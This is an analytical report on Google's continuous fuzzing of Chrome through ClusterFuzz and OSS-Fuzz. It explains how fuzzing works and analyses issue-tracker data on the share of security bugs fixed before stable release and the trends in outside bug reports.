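# Continuous large-scale fuzzing at Google and the share of bugs caught before release

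## What is continuous fuzzing, and where does it act on the way to a release?

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on very large numbers of generated inputs while tools check for crashes and other detectable faults. The name comes from a class project that Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, assigned in 1988. His team fed random input to the standard Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of those they tried. Security engineers adopted fuzzing because a crash can be a sign of a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could use.

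Continuous fuzzing runs without stopping and always tests the newest version of the code. Google has run it on its Chrome browser since late 2011, through a system called ClusterFuzz, and on other people's open-source software since 2016, through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Their records cover almost fifteen years and show how many bugs a sustained automated search finds, how many developers fix before users receive the code, and how many remain for outsiders to find. Developers of AI models now use a comparable method called automated red-teaming, in which software (usually another model) generates and scores many attempts to make a model misbehave. How far the fuzzing records can guide them depends on exactly what fuzzing does.

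### The fuzzing loop

In a made-up file format for short notes, each file starts with the four letters NOTE, followed by one byte giving the length of the text, and then the text. The note "HELLO" takes ten bytes: four for the opening letters, one for the number 5, and five for the word. A program that opens these files needs a parser, the code that splits the raw bytes into these parts. The parser in this example has a bug. It reads the length byte and copies that many bytes into the note without checking that the file contains that many.

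A fuzzer starts from a seed, here the valid HELLO file. It copies the seed, alters the copy at random (flipping a bit, deleting a byte, repeating a chunk) and runs the parser on the result. Most of these mutations reveal no bug. Changing an L to a Q gives another valid note, and changing the N gives a file that the parser rejects. But soon the fuzzer changes the 5 to, say, 200. The parser then copies 200 bytes starting at the H. Only five of them belong to the file, and the other 195 come from whatever is next in the computer's memory.

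The program need not crash at this point, because the neighbouring memory usually belongs to the same program and the operating system allows the read. The parser then returns a 200-character note with rubbish at the end. The rubbish may be valuable to an attacker, since it can contain passwords or encryption keys. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an over-long read of this kind, and in 2015 Hanno Böck showed how the fuzzer AFL could have found it.

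To catch such silent errors, engineers compile the program with a sanitizer, which Google's *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz defines as a testing tool that detects bugs while the program runs, using instrumentation added at compile time. AddressSanitizer, usually the most important one, checks the program's reads and writes against the blocks of memory the program has reserved. When the parser tries to read the eleventh byte of a ten-byte file, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the type of error and the stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the error. MemorySanitizer does the same when the program uses memory before writing anything to it. *ClusterFuzz*, a conference talk by the system's founder and its lead developer (Arya and Chang, 2019), puts the slowdown from these checks at roughly a factor of two. The checks also cover only certain kinds of fault, so they can miss a bug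 that breaks no memory rule.

If the fuzzer had started from ten random bytes instead of the seed file, it would have had to find the opening NOTE itself, because the parser rejects every input without it. Four random bytes spell NOTE about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but coverage feedback makes the search tractable. Coverage is the portion of the code that the inputs tried so far have executed, and extra instrumentation records it for every run. If the parser checks the opening letters one at a time, an input that begins with N gets one comparison further than any input before it. The fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it until a descendant begins with NO, then NOT, then NOTE. With ten positions to alter and 256 possible values for each, each step takes about 2,560 tries on average, and the whole word takes about ten thousand.

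Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* describes the same cycle at full scale. The fuzzing engine builds a corpus of retained inputs, whose coverage grows as mutation finds new ones. The method struggles when a parser compares all four letters in a single operation, because an input that matches only the N adds no coverage. Engineers then help the fuzzer by supplying seed inputs or a dictionary of likely keywords.

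The fuzzer also needs a harness, which Google calls a fuzz target. This is a short function that takes the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to one piece of the software, such as a parser. *Guided in-process fuzzing of Chrome components* (Moroz and Serebryany, 2016) includes a sample harness with only a few statements. It passes bytes to the routine that unpacks a compressed web-font format, and the AddressSanitizer report printed beneath it shows that routine writing 41,994 bytes to memory where they did not fit. Harnesses limit the search because a coverage-guided fuzzer cannot test code that no harness reaches.

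### ClusterFuzz, from 2012 to the present

A developer fuzzing one parser can read the crash reports by hand, but Chrome's security team had too many. In the Chromium Blog post *Fuzzing for Security* (2012), Abhishek Arya and Cris Neckar explained that automating only test generation and crash detection would have overloaded them at their volume, so they had automated the rest of the process as well.

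The pipeline they described first generates a constant stream of test cases and distributes them across thousands of running copies of Chrome. These copies are built from the "last known good revision", the newest source code that passes basic checks, and include AddressSanitizer, which produces a detailed report for crashes with security implications. ClusterFuzz then cuts the test case, often several hundred kilobytes long, down to the few pieces that still trigger the crash, which makes the cause much easier to see. Next it looks for the range of code changes that introduced the fault. Arya and Chang later described this step as a binary search over stored builds, which tests the middle build, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. Ten runs are enough to search a thousand builds. Finally, ClusterFuzz reruns every open crash against each new build and counts a crash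 as fixed if it no longer occurs.

In April 2012 the system ran about 50 million test cases a day, using about 6,000 simultaneous copies of Chrome on several hundred virtual machines. It had found 95 vulnerabilities by then. Its capacity had quadrupled since the start, and the team planned to quadruple it again within weeks. Each copy averaged roughly one test every ten seconds, which is slow, but each test exercised a whole browser.

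The 2016 change removed most of that overhead. Moroz and Serebryany, two Google engineers, presented libFuzzer, an engine that calls a single function inside a running program and uses coverage to guide how it alters the inputs directly in memory. They said the gain over the older method was usually a factor of thousands. In one thirty-day period, 120 of these fuzzers ran about 14.4 trillion distinct inputs, and ClusterFuzz filed 112 bugs from them, or about one per 128 billion inputs. The number of tests per day was nearly ten thousand times that of 2012, but test counts are a poor measure of effort across the years because a 2016 test was one call to one component, while a 2012 test was a page in a full browser.

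Coverage-guided fuzzing did not replace black-box fuzzing, which generates inputs without any feedback from inside the program. Black-box fuzzing still suits targets that are large, slow or unpredictable, and Arya and Chang listed Chrome fuzzers that use it to test web pages, JavaScript and the messages that pass between the browser's processes. They considered coverage-guided fuzzing preferable for small components but black-box fuzzing still necessary for testing how components work together. A black-box fuzzer takes more than a thousand lines of code to write, while a harness for coverage-guided fuzzing can take as few as five. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, describes Google still regularly running Fuzzilli, which generates JavaScript programs, on Chrome's JavaScript engine, alongside a bug-finding system built on a language model.

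In 2019 Arya and Chang reported that ClusterFuzz automated every step except writing the fuzzers and fixing the bugs. It picked a likely owner for each bug from the change that the binary search had found, filed a report, tested daily for a fix and closed the report itself. It filed reports only for crashes that it could reproduce or that kept recurring. At the time, the system ran 5,000 fuzzers on 25,000 processor cores. In announcing the public release of ClusterFuzz's code, Google (2019) said that the system often detected bugs within hours of their introduction and verified fixes within a day.

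The most recent figures for scale are larger. ClusterFuzz's documentation gives 30,000 virtual machines for Google's instance, and the ClusterFuzz README, whose bug totals run to February 2023, gives 100,000 for the instance behind OSS-Fuzz. A virtual machine can be almost any size, so neither number can be converted into the 2019 count of cores or the 2012 count of Chrome copies. Growth since 2012 has plainly been large, but its exact rate can't be calculated from these figures.

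OSS-Fuzz, launched in December 2016, offers the same machinery free to open-source projects. According to Google's *FAQ*, it is a working instance of ClusterFuzz plus the build scripts and contact details of each project. In the process described on Google's *Architecture* page, a project's maintainer or a volunteer writes one or more harnesses and connects them to the project's build system. Once Google has accepted the project, its machines build and fuzz the code, and ClusterFuzz reports what it finds to a tracker and copies the project's owners. The developers write the fix and ClusterFuzz confirms it. The report becomes public when the fix is confirmed or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. The same harness can serve several fuzzing engines, and Google's *OSS-Fuzz* supports libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz.

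Google can find bugs in these projects, but it does not control when the bugs are fixed or when the fixes are released. Each project sets its own release schedule, and some users build directly from the latest source. So "caught before release" is fairly exact for Chrome but much less so for OSS-Fuzz.

### One change on its way to users

Google builds Chrome from the open-source project Chromium and distributes it through four channels. Canary and Dev carry the newest code, Beta carries the next version in preparation, and Stable carries the version that the vast majority of users install, according to Google's *What are Chrome release channels?* This report counts only Stable versions as stable releases and calls versions in the other three channels development releases, which are used mainly by testers and developers.

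Suppose a developer made a change containing a memory error on 20 August 2026. The dates below come from the Chrome 154 schedule in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

| Date | Where the faulty code is | Who can meet the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | On main, the shared line of development, and soon in Canary | ClusterFuzz; testers; anyone who reads the public source |
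| 31 August | On a separate branch for Chrome 154 as well | The same people and tools, but a fix on main now also needs copying to the branch |
| 2 September | In Beta | A wider circle of testers |
| 9 September | In an "early stable" release | The first ordinary users, and attackers who target them |
| 22 September | In Stable | Most users, within a week or two, and attackers |
| After discovery | Fixed on main, still present on users' machines | Attackers who study the published fix |

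Chromium's source is public, so an outside researcher or an attacker can start looking for bugs in the new code in August, on the same day as ClusterFuzz. But an attacker gains little from a bug that only testers have, so the weeks before Stable are valuable to the defender. Fixing a bug in that period takes a developer some work, and few people are exposed to it. After 22 September, developers have to release the same fix before anyone who has noticed the bug exploits it.

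The length of that period depends on the release cycle, which has changed. Under the schedule in Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, developers worked on each version for four weeks on main, and the version then spent four more weeks on its branch before reaching Stable. Google adopted this four-week cycle in 2021, replacing a slower one, and switched to a two-week cycle with Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026. By the published dates, a change bound for Chrome 154 would have waited between 29 and 57 days under the four-week cycle, depending on when it landed, and waits between 22 and 36 days under the two-week cycle. Fuzzers therefore have less time to find bugs before release than they did when most of Chrome's records accumulated.

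A fix appears in Chrome's public source before it reaches users, and an attacker who reads it can work out the bug and attack people who have not yet updated. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, present Google's two-week release cycle as a way to keep this interval, called the patch gap, small at a time when automated discovery tools and outside reports are producing more patches. The Stable channel has also received weekly security updates since 2023, and *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a trial of two a week. Even after a prompt release, some people remain exposed until they restart the browser, because the new version does not take effect before then.

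The example so far concerns a regression, a bug that a recent change introduced into code that worked before. ClusterFuzz also finds latent bugs, which have gone undiscovered in released code, sometimes for years. It may find one because somebody wrote a new harness, or because the corpus grew to include inputs that reach that part of the program. Finding a latent bug is a success for fuzzing, but it doesn't count as a catch before release, because every Stable user already has the bug. Distinguishing regressions from latent bugs requires the date of the faulty change as well as the date of discovery, and a tally of ClusterFuzz's finds includes only the date of discovery.

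### Crashes, bugs, CVEs and rewards

Published figures on Chrome's security use several different units, and they differ in size by orders of magnitude.

A crash is a single failed run. One faulty line can produce thousands of crashes in a day, so ClusterFuzz sorts them into unique bugs. Arya and Chang described the signature it uses, which combines the type of crash, the three most informative function names at the top of the stack trace, and a flag for security relevance. Crashes with the same signature count as one bug, and a slower second pass groups signatures that differ by only a few characters. This method is approximate, since it can merge two mistakes in the same function into one bug or count one mistake twice when it surfaces in two distant places.

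A security bug is a bug whose crash type suggests that an attacker could use it, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. Google's glossary includes reading or writing past the end of a block of memory and using a block after the program has released it, but not timeouts or running out of memory. Arya and Chang recommended assuming that all memory corruption is exploitable, because analyzing each bug's impact in depth would not scale. Of the 40,000 bugs they reported in 2019, they classed more than 8,500 as vulnerabilities, over 5,000 of those in Chrome. Most bugs that fuzzing finds are therefore not vulnerabilities even under this broad definition, and an unknown share of those that qualify would be of no use to a real attacker.

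A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* explains that a bug receives a CVE number only when its fix ships in a Stable release. Before that, the security team member on duty, the "security shepherd", confirms the report and rates its severity, a developer fixes the bug on main, and the team decides whether to copy the fix to the release branches. A bug that ClusterFuzz finds in August and a developer fixes before September's release will ordinarily never get a CVE number. CVE counts therefore leave out the cases in which continuous fuzzing worked best, and anyone who judges the method by them will underrate it.

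A rewarded report is one for which Google paid an outsider under its reward programme, after a panel weighed the severity of the bug and the quality of the report. Many sound reports earn nothing, and Google's own staff and tools are not eligible. The release notes for Chrome 152, from Google (2026), give a total of 327 security fixes. One entry is for a critical bug reported by an outsider under the name Goodluck, with an issue number, a CVE and a $25,000 reward. Another is for a critical bug reported by Google, with a CVE and no reward. The total therefore can't be read as a count of outside reports or of bugs found by Google's tools. The same applies to the chart of security bugs fixed per stable version that Google published in July 2026.

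Some bugs can be counted as either internal or external reports. Since before 2016, Google has accepted fuzzers written by outsiders, run them on ClusterFuzz and nominated the bugs they find for rewards. In 2016, Moroz and Serebryany announced that the program was open to everyone. Because an outsider writes the fuzzer and Google runs it, whether a bug it finds is classed as internal or external depends on who is counting.

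## What share of Chrome's security bugs were fixed before users got them?

ClusterFuzz had found 95 vulnerabilities by April 2012, and developers had fixed 44 of them (46%) before the faulty code reached a stable release, according to Arya and Neckar's Chromium Blog post.

Some of the remaining 51 may have been latent bugs, which Stable users had before ClusterFuzz started, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures. Arya and Neckar did not say how many of the 95 were latent. ClusterFuzz and the developers had stopped 46% of regressions if none were latent, or 44 of 60 (73%) if 35 were. Arya and Neckar expected regressions in stable releases to become less and less common as the system grew, but testing that forecast would require a later count that separates regressions from latent bugs.

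Google's later totals for ClusterFuzz are much larger, but they don't show how many bugs were fixed before users got them. In its own reports, collected in Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), the Chrome security team credited ClusterFuzz and the AddressSanitizer developers with 132 security bugs in the first quarter of 2013. The team also said that ClusterFuzz had helped to find and fix 822 bugs by 1 July of that year. *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (Arya, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gave a total of more than 16,000 bugs in Chrome. If that total and the 822 count the same thing, the average between them was about 2,700 bugs a year. By May 2022 the project's published total had passed 25,000, but that figure covered Google's software in general, with Chrome as one example.

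These lifetime totals include bugs of every kind. A little under a third of the 16,000 were vulnerabilities, based on the 5,000 or more that Arya and Chang counted in Chrome the same year.

The totals also include bugs found by fuzzers that outsiders contributed. In a 2013 trial, seven of these fuzzers found 26 bugs. Google's *Chrome Fuzzer Program update and how to* (2019) announced a bonus of $1,000 per new vulnerability, double the earlier amount, on top of the normal reward. Some fuzzers contributed years before were still finding security bugs because Chrome's code kept changing. Still, outsiders' fuzzers seem to account for only a modest share of the total. In 2021 they earned their authors $58,000 of the almost $3.3 million that Google paid for Chrome and ChromeOS bugs.

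### The yearly counts

The best evidence comes from Chromium's issue tracker, where both Google's staff and outsiders report bugs. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the tracker's security reports from 2 September 2008 to 13 September 2022 and kept 25,358 valid ones. To tell which release each bug had reached, they used the Security_Impact label, whose main values are Head (the newest code), Beta and Stable. They grouped Head and Beta as development releases.

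The label suits the question well. Under an early version of Chromium's labelling rules, *Security Labels And Components*, each bug got only the label of the earliest branch it affected, out of Stable, Beta and Head. Stable has the oldest code, so a bug present in both Stable and the newest code was labelled Stable. Bugs labelled Beta or Head had not yet reached ordinary users.

The table gives the counts from Atefi and colleagues for each year. The two percentage columns are calculated from their figures.

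| Year of report | Affecting development releases only | Affecting Stable | Development share | Reports with a usable label, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 103 | 716 | 13% | 51% |
| 2013 | 96 | 551 | 15% | 44% |
| 2014 | 338 | 776 | 30% | 62% |
| 2015 | 401 | 651 | 38% | 67% |
| 2016 | 538 | 637 | 46% | 60% |
| 2017 | 665 | 941 | 41% | 61% |
| 2018 | 794 | 875 | 48% | 61% |
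| 2019 | 1,066 | 860 | 55% | 61% |
| 2020 | 512 | 685 | 43% | 50% |
| 2021 | 624 | 435 | 59% | 38% |
| 2022 (to 13 September) | 160 | 44 | 78% | 22% |

At face value, the development share was about 3% before 2012 (28 of 1,009 reports), then rose from 13% in 2012 to 46% in 2016, 55% in 2019 and 59% in 2021. Over the whole period it was 40% (5,325 of 13,477).

The figures at both ends of this rise are doubtful because Chromium changed how it labelled bugs. At the end of 2013 the security team introduced Sheriffbot, a program that adds and corrects labels. In 2014 the proportion of reports with a usable label jumped from 44% to 62%. Most of the increase was in development labels, which went from 7% of all reports to 19%, while stable labels went only from 37% to 43%. Some of the increase may be real, since ClusterFuzz gained Windows support and several new fuzzers at about the same time. But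 the same jump would appear if people had seldom labelled bugs that hadn't reached users, and Sheriffbot then began to label them.

The 2013 counts also suggest that labels are missing. ClusterFuzz accounted for 132 security bugs in the first quarter of that year. If developers fixed 46% of those before a stable release, as they had in the system's first months, they fixed about 60 that quarter. The tracker has only 96 development reports from all finders for the whole of 2013.

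The labels changed again in 2021. Under Chromium's *Security Labels*, the rules that accompanied Chrome 95, Sheriffbot derives the impact label from a list of the Chrome versions that contain the bug. The label also has a new value, Extended, for a slower release channel meant for organisations that vet software changes before adopting them. Atefi and colleagues sorted bugs into Stable, Beta and Head. Bugs labelled Extended are old and have reached users, so if the analysis left them out, the figures in the stable column for 2021 and 2022 are too low.

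The counts fit that explanation. Development reports made up about 22% of all reports in both 2020 and 2021, but stable reports fell from 29% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 5% in 2022. If stable reports had stayed at 29% in 2021, the development share that year would have been 44% instead of 59%, about the same as in 2020.

The 2022 figure has another weakness. Chromium normally makes a security report public 14 weeks after closing it. If the researchers collected their data that September, they would have missed many reports from the summer, and bugs that developers had fixed quickly would be overrepresented in the reports they could see. Those are mostly development bugs, so the 78% is probably an artefact of when the data was collected.

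The data from 2014 to 2019 are the most reliable. Between 60% and 67% of reports had a usable label each year, and the development share rose from 30% to 55%. The fall to 43% in 2020 is harder to explain. Development reports halved that year, and all internal reports together fell by almost as much. The security team retired about 50 fuzzers that spring, but it described them as duplicates or no longer needed, so retiring them should not have led to many missed bugs.

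### What the missing reports could change

Even in 2019, the series omits 1,223 of the 3,149 reports. The development share would be 34% if all those bugs had reached Stable and 73% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, partly because the missing reports include some groups that would raise the share and others that would lower it.

Atefi and colleagues excluded reports marked as affecting both stable and development releases. Under Chromium's own rule, those belong with the stable reports, so excluding them makes the development share too high. The study also excluded bugs labeled None, which usually means the bug is in a feature that is off by default. Ordinary users are not exposed to such a bug, and developers who fix it before turning the feature on have caught it in time, so excluding these bugs makes the share too low. The study gives no count for either group.

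Outside reports are also less likely to have a usable label. Among reports with one, 50.1% of internal reports and 78.9% of outside reports concerned stable releases. Those percentages agree with the overall figure of 60% only if about 66% of internal reports and about 40% of outside ones had a usable label. If the unlabelled reports of each origin split the same way as the labelled ones, which nobody has checked, the development share for the whole period falls slightly, from 40% to 36%.

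Counting duplicate reports affects the result even less. Of the 25,358 reports, 3,905 are duplicates, and duplicates are more common for bugs in stable releases. Removing the duplicates would raise the overall development share by about one percentage point.

The series covers bugs from all finders, so it doesn't measure ClusterFuzz alone. The closest available measure comes from splitting the reports by origin. Almost exactly half of the labelled internal reports concerned development releases only, close to the 46% that Google gave for ClusterFuzz in 2012. But internal reports also include bugs that Google's engineers found by other means, such as reading the code.

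Outsiders also caught some bugs early, with about a fifth of their labelled reports concerning only development releases. By early 2023, so many outsiders were reporting bugs in newly landed code that Google stopped paying for bugs in code less than 48 hours old and began deciding case by case on bugs less than a week old. According to Chromium's update for that quarter, the change had already reduced the number of reports that duplicated finds by ClusterFuzz and other internal means.

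Atefi and colleagues applied a similar analysis to Firefox and found the opposite trend, with the development share falling from 57% in 2012 to 40% in 2021. They had no impact label for Firefox bugs, so they counted a bug as stable if Mozilla had listed it in a public security advisory and as a development bug otherwise. Any stable bug missing from the advisories was therefore counted as a development bug. Because the percentages depend so much on how bugs are sorted, the Chrome and Firefox levels are not comparable, and the opposite trends do not show that Google's testing improved while Mozilla's got worse.

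### From the report to the fix

A label of Head or Beta means that somebody found the bug before it reached Stable, but not necessarily that a developer fixed it by then. Fix times suggest that developers usually did. Atefi and colleagues found that Chromium developers took an average of 12 days from the first report to fix bugs in development releases, and 81 days to fix bugs in stable releases.

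Twelve days is short compared with the four to eight weeks a change waited before release under Chrome's four-week cycle, and the cycle was slower for most of the years in the study. If ClusterFuzz finds a regression within a day or two after it is introduced and a developer fixes it 12 days later, it never reaches Stable users.

A bug found in the last week of Beta leaves no such margin. For these cases, Chromium's 2021 rules have Sheriffbot label regressions of high or medium severity that have not yet reached Stable. The label is meant to hold back the stable release until someone fixes the bug. A critical regression blocks even the Beta release. The rules mention no block for low-severity regressions, so some may have shipped even though Google knew about them.

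Sheriffbot also replaces an impact label that no longer matches the affected version. If it does this while bugs are still open, an open bug found in Beta becomes a Stable bug on the day its version goes to ordinary users. The development column then comes close to counting the bugs that developers fixed before users got them.

The same relabelling would exaggerate the difference between the two averages, because each slow fix would move from the development group to the stable one. So the figures do not show that a given bug takes almost seven times as long to fix once it has shipped. The averages also depend on the mix of bugs. Critical bugs took 28 days to fix on average, and low-severity ones took 114. Bugs in the JavaScript engine took 13 days, and bugs in the browser's user interface took 88. A regression found by ClusterFuzz is also easier to fix than most bugs, because ClusterFuzz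 has already narrowed down the cause and the developer may have written the faulty line that same week.

After a bug in Stable is fixed, users remain exposed until the fix reaches them. The 2021 rules keep reports closed to the public for 14 weeks because a fix could take about 12 weeks, or two release cycles, to reach Stable by the normal route. Fixes for critical and high-severity bugs can get there sooner because Sheriffbot automatically requests permission to copy them to the release branches. Users were also exposed while the bug was in Stable but not yet reported, a period the 81 days don't include. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, all of which affected stable releases.

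### Bugs that nobody has found

All the shares so far are shares of known bugs. Let P be the number of bugs caught before Stable, S the number that people found after they had reached Stable, and U the number in Stable that nobody has found yet. The table shows

P / (P + S),

but the share of all bugs that developers caught in time is

P / (P + S + U).

In 2019, P was 1,066 and S was 860, so the measured share was 1,066 / 1,926, or 55%. If another 1,000 bugs were still hidden (U = 1,000), the share would be 1,066 / 2,926, or 36%. With 3,000 hidden bugs, it would be 22%. U can't be negative, so if the labels are right, the true share is at most the measured one. How much lower it is depends on U, which nobody can count directly. Assuming 1,000 hidden bugs isn't excessive, given that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in just two versions of Chrome in 2026, although some of those bugs may not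 have existed in 2019.

The formula works properly only for a group of bugs introduced in the same year. The table groups bugs by the year they were reported, and the two groupings behave quite differently.

Suppose developers introduced 100 security bugs into a browser in 2019. Testing caught 50 of them before release, and by the end of the year people had found another 20 in Stable, so the measured share caught before release was 50 of 70, or 71%. By 2026 people had found 20 more in Stable, which lowered the share to 50 of 90, or 56%. The last ten are still hidden, so the true share is 50%. Later discoveries add only to the bugs found in Stable, so the measured share for a given year's bugs can only fall over time, and a recent year's share will always be too high.

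In a table arranged by year of report, the 20 bugs found in 2026 count against 2026 and have no effect on the 2019 figure. A better search for latent bugs therefore lowers the measured share. If a new tool had found 500 additional old bugs in Chrome in 2019, the share for that year would have dropped from 55% to 44%, even though developers would have caught just as many bugs before release and users would have been safer once the fixes arrived.

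Between 2014 and 2019, development reports more than tripled, from 338 to 1,066, while stable reports rose slightly, from 776 to 860. The share caught early therefore did not rise because people were finding fewer old bugs. It is unclear whether developers and their tools were catching a larger part of the new bugs, or whether Chrome's growing code simply had more new bugs to catch. Telling these apart would require counting bugs by the date of the faulty change instead.

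Even that date can be misleading. The Chrome security team's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes code that is safe until a small, unrelated change elsewhere turns it into a serious vulnerability, so a day-old vulnerability can involve code written ten years earlier. The share of bugs caught before release should be based on the date of the later change, since users were not at risk until they received it.

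### A figure from 2026

The same post reports that tools built on language models kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May 2026, including one that the team called critical. Google runs Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, and a related tool called CodeMender every 24 hours on all new changes to Chrome's code.

In the formula, the 20 are part of P for a single month. Google published no count of the regressions that the same tools missed in May, so the 20 can't be converted into a share. It is also unclear how many of the 20 fuzzing would have missed, because fuzzers test the same new code and might have found some of them a few days later. The team still considers fuzzing especially effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

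These tools check changes as they arrive, so most of the bugs they find should be regressions, whereas the 95 vulnerabilities of 2012 included an unknown number of old bugs. Calculating a share for May 2026 would also require counting the vulnerabilities that entered Chrome's code that month and reached Stable, which people will still be finding for years.

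## Did outside reports to Chrome fall as Google's fuzzing grew?

No, they rose. Atefi and colleagues counted 741 valid security reports on Chromium from outsiders for 2012, the first full year of ClusterFuzz, and 1,665 for 2021.

Outside reports rose as Google's fuzzing grew, though there was good reason to expect a fall. If fuzzers and outsiders look for the same bugs, each bug that ClusterFuzz finds first is one fewer for an outsider to report. The rise counts against the simplest version of this substitution view, in which automated testing leaves outsiders almost nothing to find. But outsiders might have reported even more bugs if Google had never fuzzed Chrome, and the yearly counts can't show whether they would have.

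### Who reported what

Atefi and colleagues counted a report as internal if it came from ClusterFuzz or from an email address at google.com, chromium.org or gserviceaccount.com, unless a label marked it as an outsider's. They then corrected exceptions by hand, such as a Gmail address that seemed to belong to a member of Chrome's security team.

Some outsiders write to Google privately, and an employee or ClusterFuzz then files the bug on the tracker. To find the real reporter, the researchers checked the people copied on the report and searched the comments for phrases such as "credits to" or "congratulations" beside one of their names. They used Chrome's release notes to identify some of the remaining reporters. They classified 13,137 of the 25,358 valid reports as internal and 12,221 as outside, and identified the outsider's address for 98% of the outside reports.

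One reporter is hard to classify because he worked on Chrome's security team until 2013, left Google, and later reported a few bugs as an outsider. The researchers counted him as an outsider. If they also did so for his years at Google, some early outside reports were really internal, and the rise since 2012 was slightly steeper than the table shows.

For Firefox, the researchers counted a report as internal unless Mozilla had tagged it as external or flagged it for a bounty. After reading the comments, they reclassified about 650 more as outside reports. The table gives their counts for both browsers and the outside share calculated from those counts.

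| Year | Chromium, internal | Chromium, outside | Outside share | Firefox, internal | Firefox, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 146 | 83 | 36% | – | – |
| 2010 | 455 | 436 | 49% | – | – |
| 2011 | 632 | 590 | 48% | – | – |
| 2012 | 867 | 741 | 46% | 502 | 196 |
| 2013 | 833 | 638 | 43% | 549 | 213 |
| 2014 | 1,023 | 761 | 43% | 510 | 173 |
| 2015 | 762 | 801 | 51% | 460 | 236 |
| 2016 | 915 | 1,037 | 53% | 461 | 246 |
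| 2017 | 1,590 | 1,024 | 39% | 555 | 282 |
| 2018 | 1,551 | 1,164 | 43% | 329 | 169 |
| 2019 | 1,908 | 1,241 | 39% | 311 | 131 |
| 2020 | 1,039 | 1,338 | 56% | 275 | 84 |
| 2021 | 1,130 | 1,665 | 60% | 206 | 88 |
| 2022 (to September) | 263 | 674 | 72% | 57 | 17 |

Between 2012 and 2019, Chromium's internal reports grew by 120% and its outside reports by 67%. Over the next two years internal reports fell by 41%, while outside reports rose by another 34%.

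### How many of the outside reports were real?

"Valid" is a loose term in these counts. Atefi and colleagues dropped a report only if Google had marked it, or the original it duplicated, as Invalid. But Google warns in its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* that it may instead mark a report of a merely theoretical bug as WontFix. The researchers described no step for removing such reports, so some of the 1,665 may not describe a real vulnerability.

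Duplicates alone can't explain the rise. The tracker has 373 duplicate reports for 2021. Even if outsiders had sent all of them, they would still have sent 1,292 original reports that year, far more than the 741 reports of all kinds they sent in 2012.

Counting only reports with a severity rating is a stricter test, because the security team rates a bug when it confirms the report. The share of all reports with a rating fell from 74% in 2012 to 60% in 2021. Atefi and colleagues did not split the rated reports by origin, but there were 1,685 rated reports and 1,130 internal reports in 2021, so at least 555 outside reports must have had a rating. In 2012, at most 741 did. The number of rated outside reports could therefore have fallen.

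That would require nearly all internal reports in 2021 and nearly all outside reports in 2012 to have had ratings, which is unlikely. If internal and outside reports had ratings equally often within each year, rated outside reports rose from about 545 in 2012 to about 1,000 in 2021. Outsiders probably reported more real bugs in 2021 than in 2012, but how many more is unclear.

### The years when the counts moved apart

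The best evidence for substitution comes from 2015, when internal reports fell by 26% and outside reports rose by 5%, and 2020, when internal reports fell by 46% and outside reports rose by 8%. If substitution explains this, Google's tools left more bugs for outsiders to find in those years. The reverse happened in 2017, when internal reports rose by 74% and outside reports fell by 1%.

The sizes of these changes don't match well, though. In 2020 Google's staff and tools sent 869 fewer reports than the year before, while outsiders sent only 97 more. If fuzzers had missed hundreds of new bugs that year, many would also have reached stable releases, but labelled reports on those releases fell too, from 860 to 685.

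Outsiders may have needed more time to make up for the fall in internal reports. Between 2019 and 2021, internal reports fell by 778 and outside reports rose by 424, which would offset more than half of the fall. This is the comparison most favourable to the substitution view. But Google's payments for Chrome bugs almost tripled over the same two years, and higher pay could also explain the rise.

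The pattern is even weaker when every year is included. Across the nine year-to-year changes from 2012 to 2021, the two counts moved in the same direction five times and in opposite directions four times. The correlation between the changes is −0.04, practically zero, but it should be clearly negative if fuzzing strongly and immediately replaced outside reports. With only nine changes, though, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

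In Firefox, internal and outside reports mostly moved together. Between 2017 and 2021, internal reports fell by 63% and outside reports by 69%. Much of the decline happened in 2018, when internal reports fell by 41% and outside reports by 40%. Such similar drops suggest a common cause. There may have been fewer bugs to find, or Mozilla may have changed what it labelled as a security bug.

Years of fuzzing may have helped remove so many bugs from Firefox that Mozilla's staff and outsiders both found fewer. Fuzzing would then have reduced outside reports even though the internal and outside counts fell together. But both counts would also have fallen if people had lost interest in looking for bugs in Firefox.

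### What a rise or a fall would mean

Suppose a browser has 4,000 bugs that outsiders could find in a year. Fuzzers remove 20% of them first, and outsiders find and report a quarter of the remaining 3,200, or 800. Some years later, the fuzzers remove 50%. If nothing else has changed, outsiders find and report a quarter of the remaining 2,000, or 500.

But suppose higher rewards have drawn in more people, and outsiders now find half of the bugs the fuzzers leave. They report 1,000 bugs, 25% more than before, even though the fuzzers remove more than twice as many as they used to. Without the fuzzers, the same outsiders would have found 2,000.

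In general, the number of outside reports is

R = B × (1 − f) × s,

where B is the number of bugs within outsiders' reach, f is the fraction that fuzzers remove first, and s is the fraction of the rest that outsiders find and report. For Chromium, R rose by 67% between 2012 and 2019. If f rose from 20% to 50% in that time, B × s must have grown to about 2.7 times its earlier size. If f stayed the same, B × s grew by only 67%. Nobody has measured B, f or s for Chrome, so the counts fit either story.

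On the substitution view, a fall in R would mean that fuzzers were finding bugs before outsiders could, and a rise would mean that new code or greater effort by outsiders had outweighed this effect. If fuzzers and outsiders mostly find different bugs, f is close to zero for the bugs that outsiders look for. A fall in R would then mean that outsiders were searching less or had already found the easy bugs, and a rise would mean the opposite. Since R could rise or fall on either view, the direction of the change can't show which view is right.

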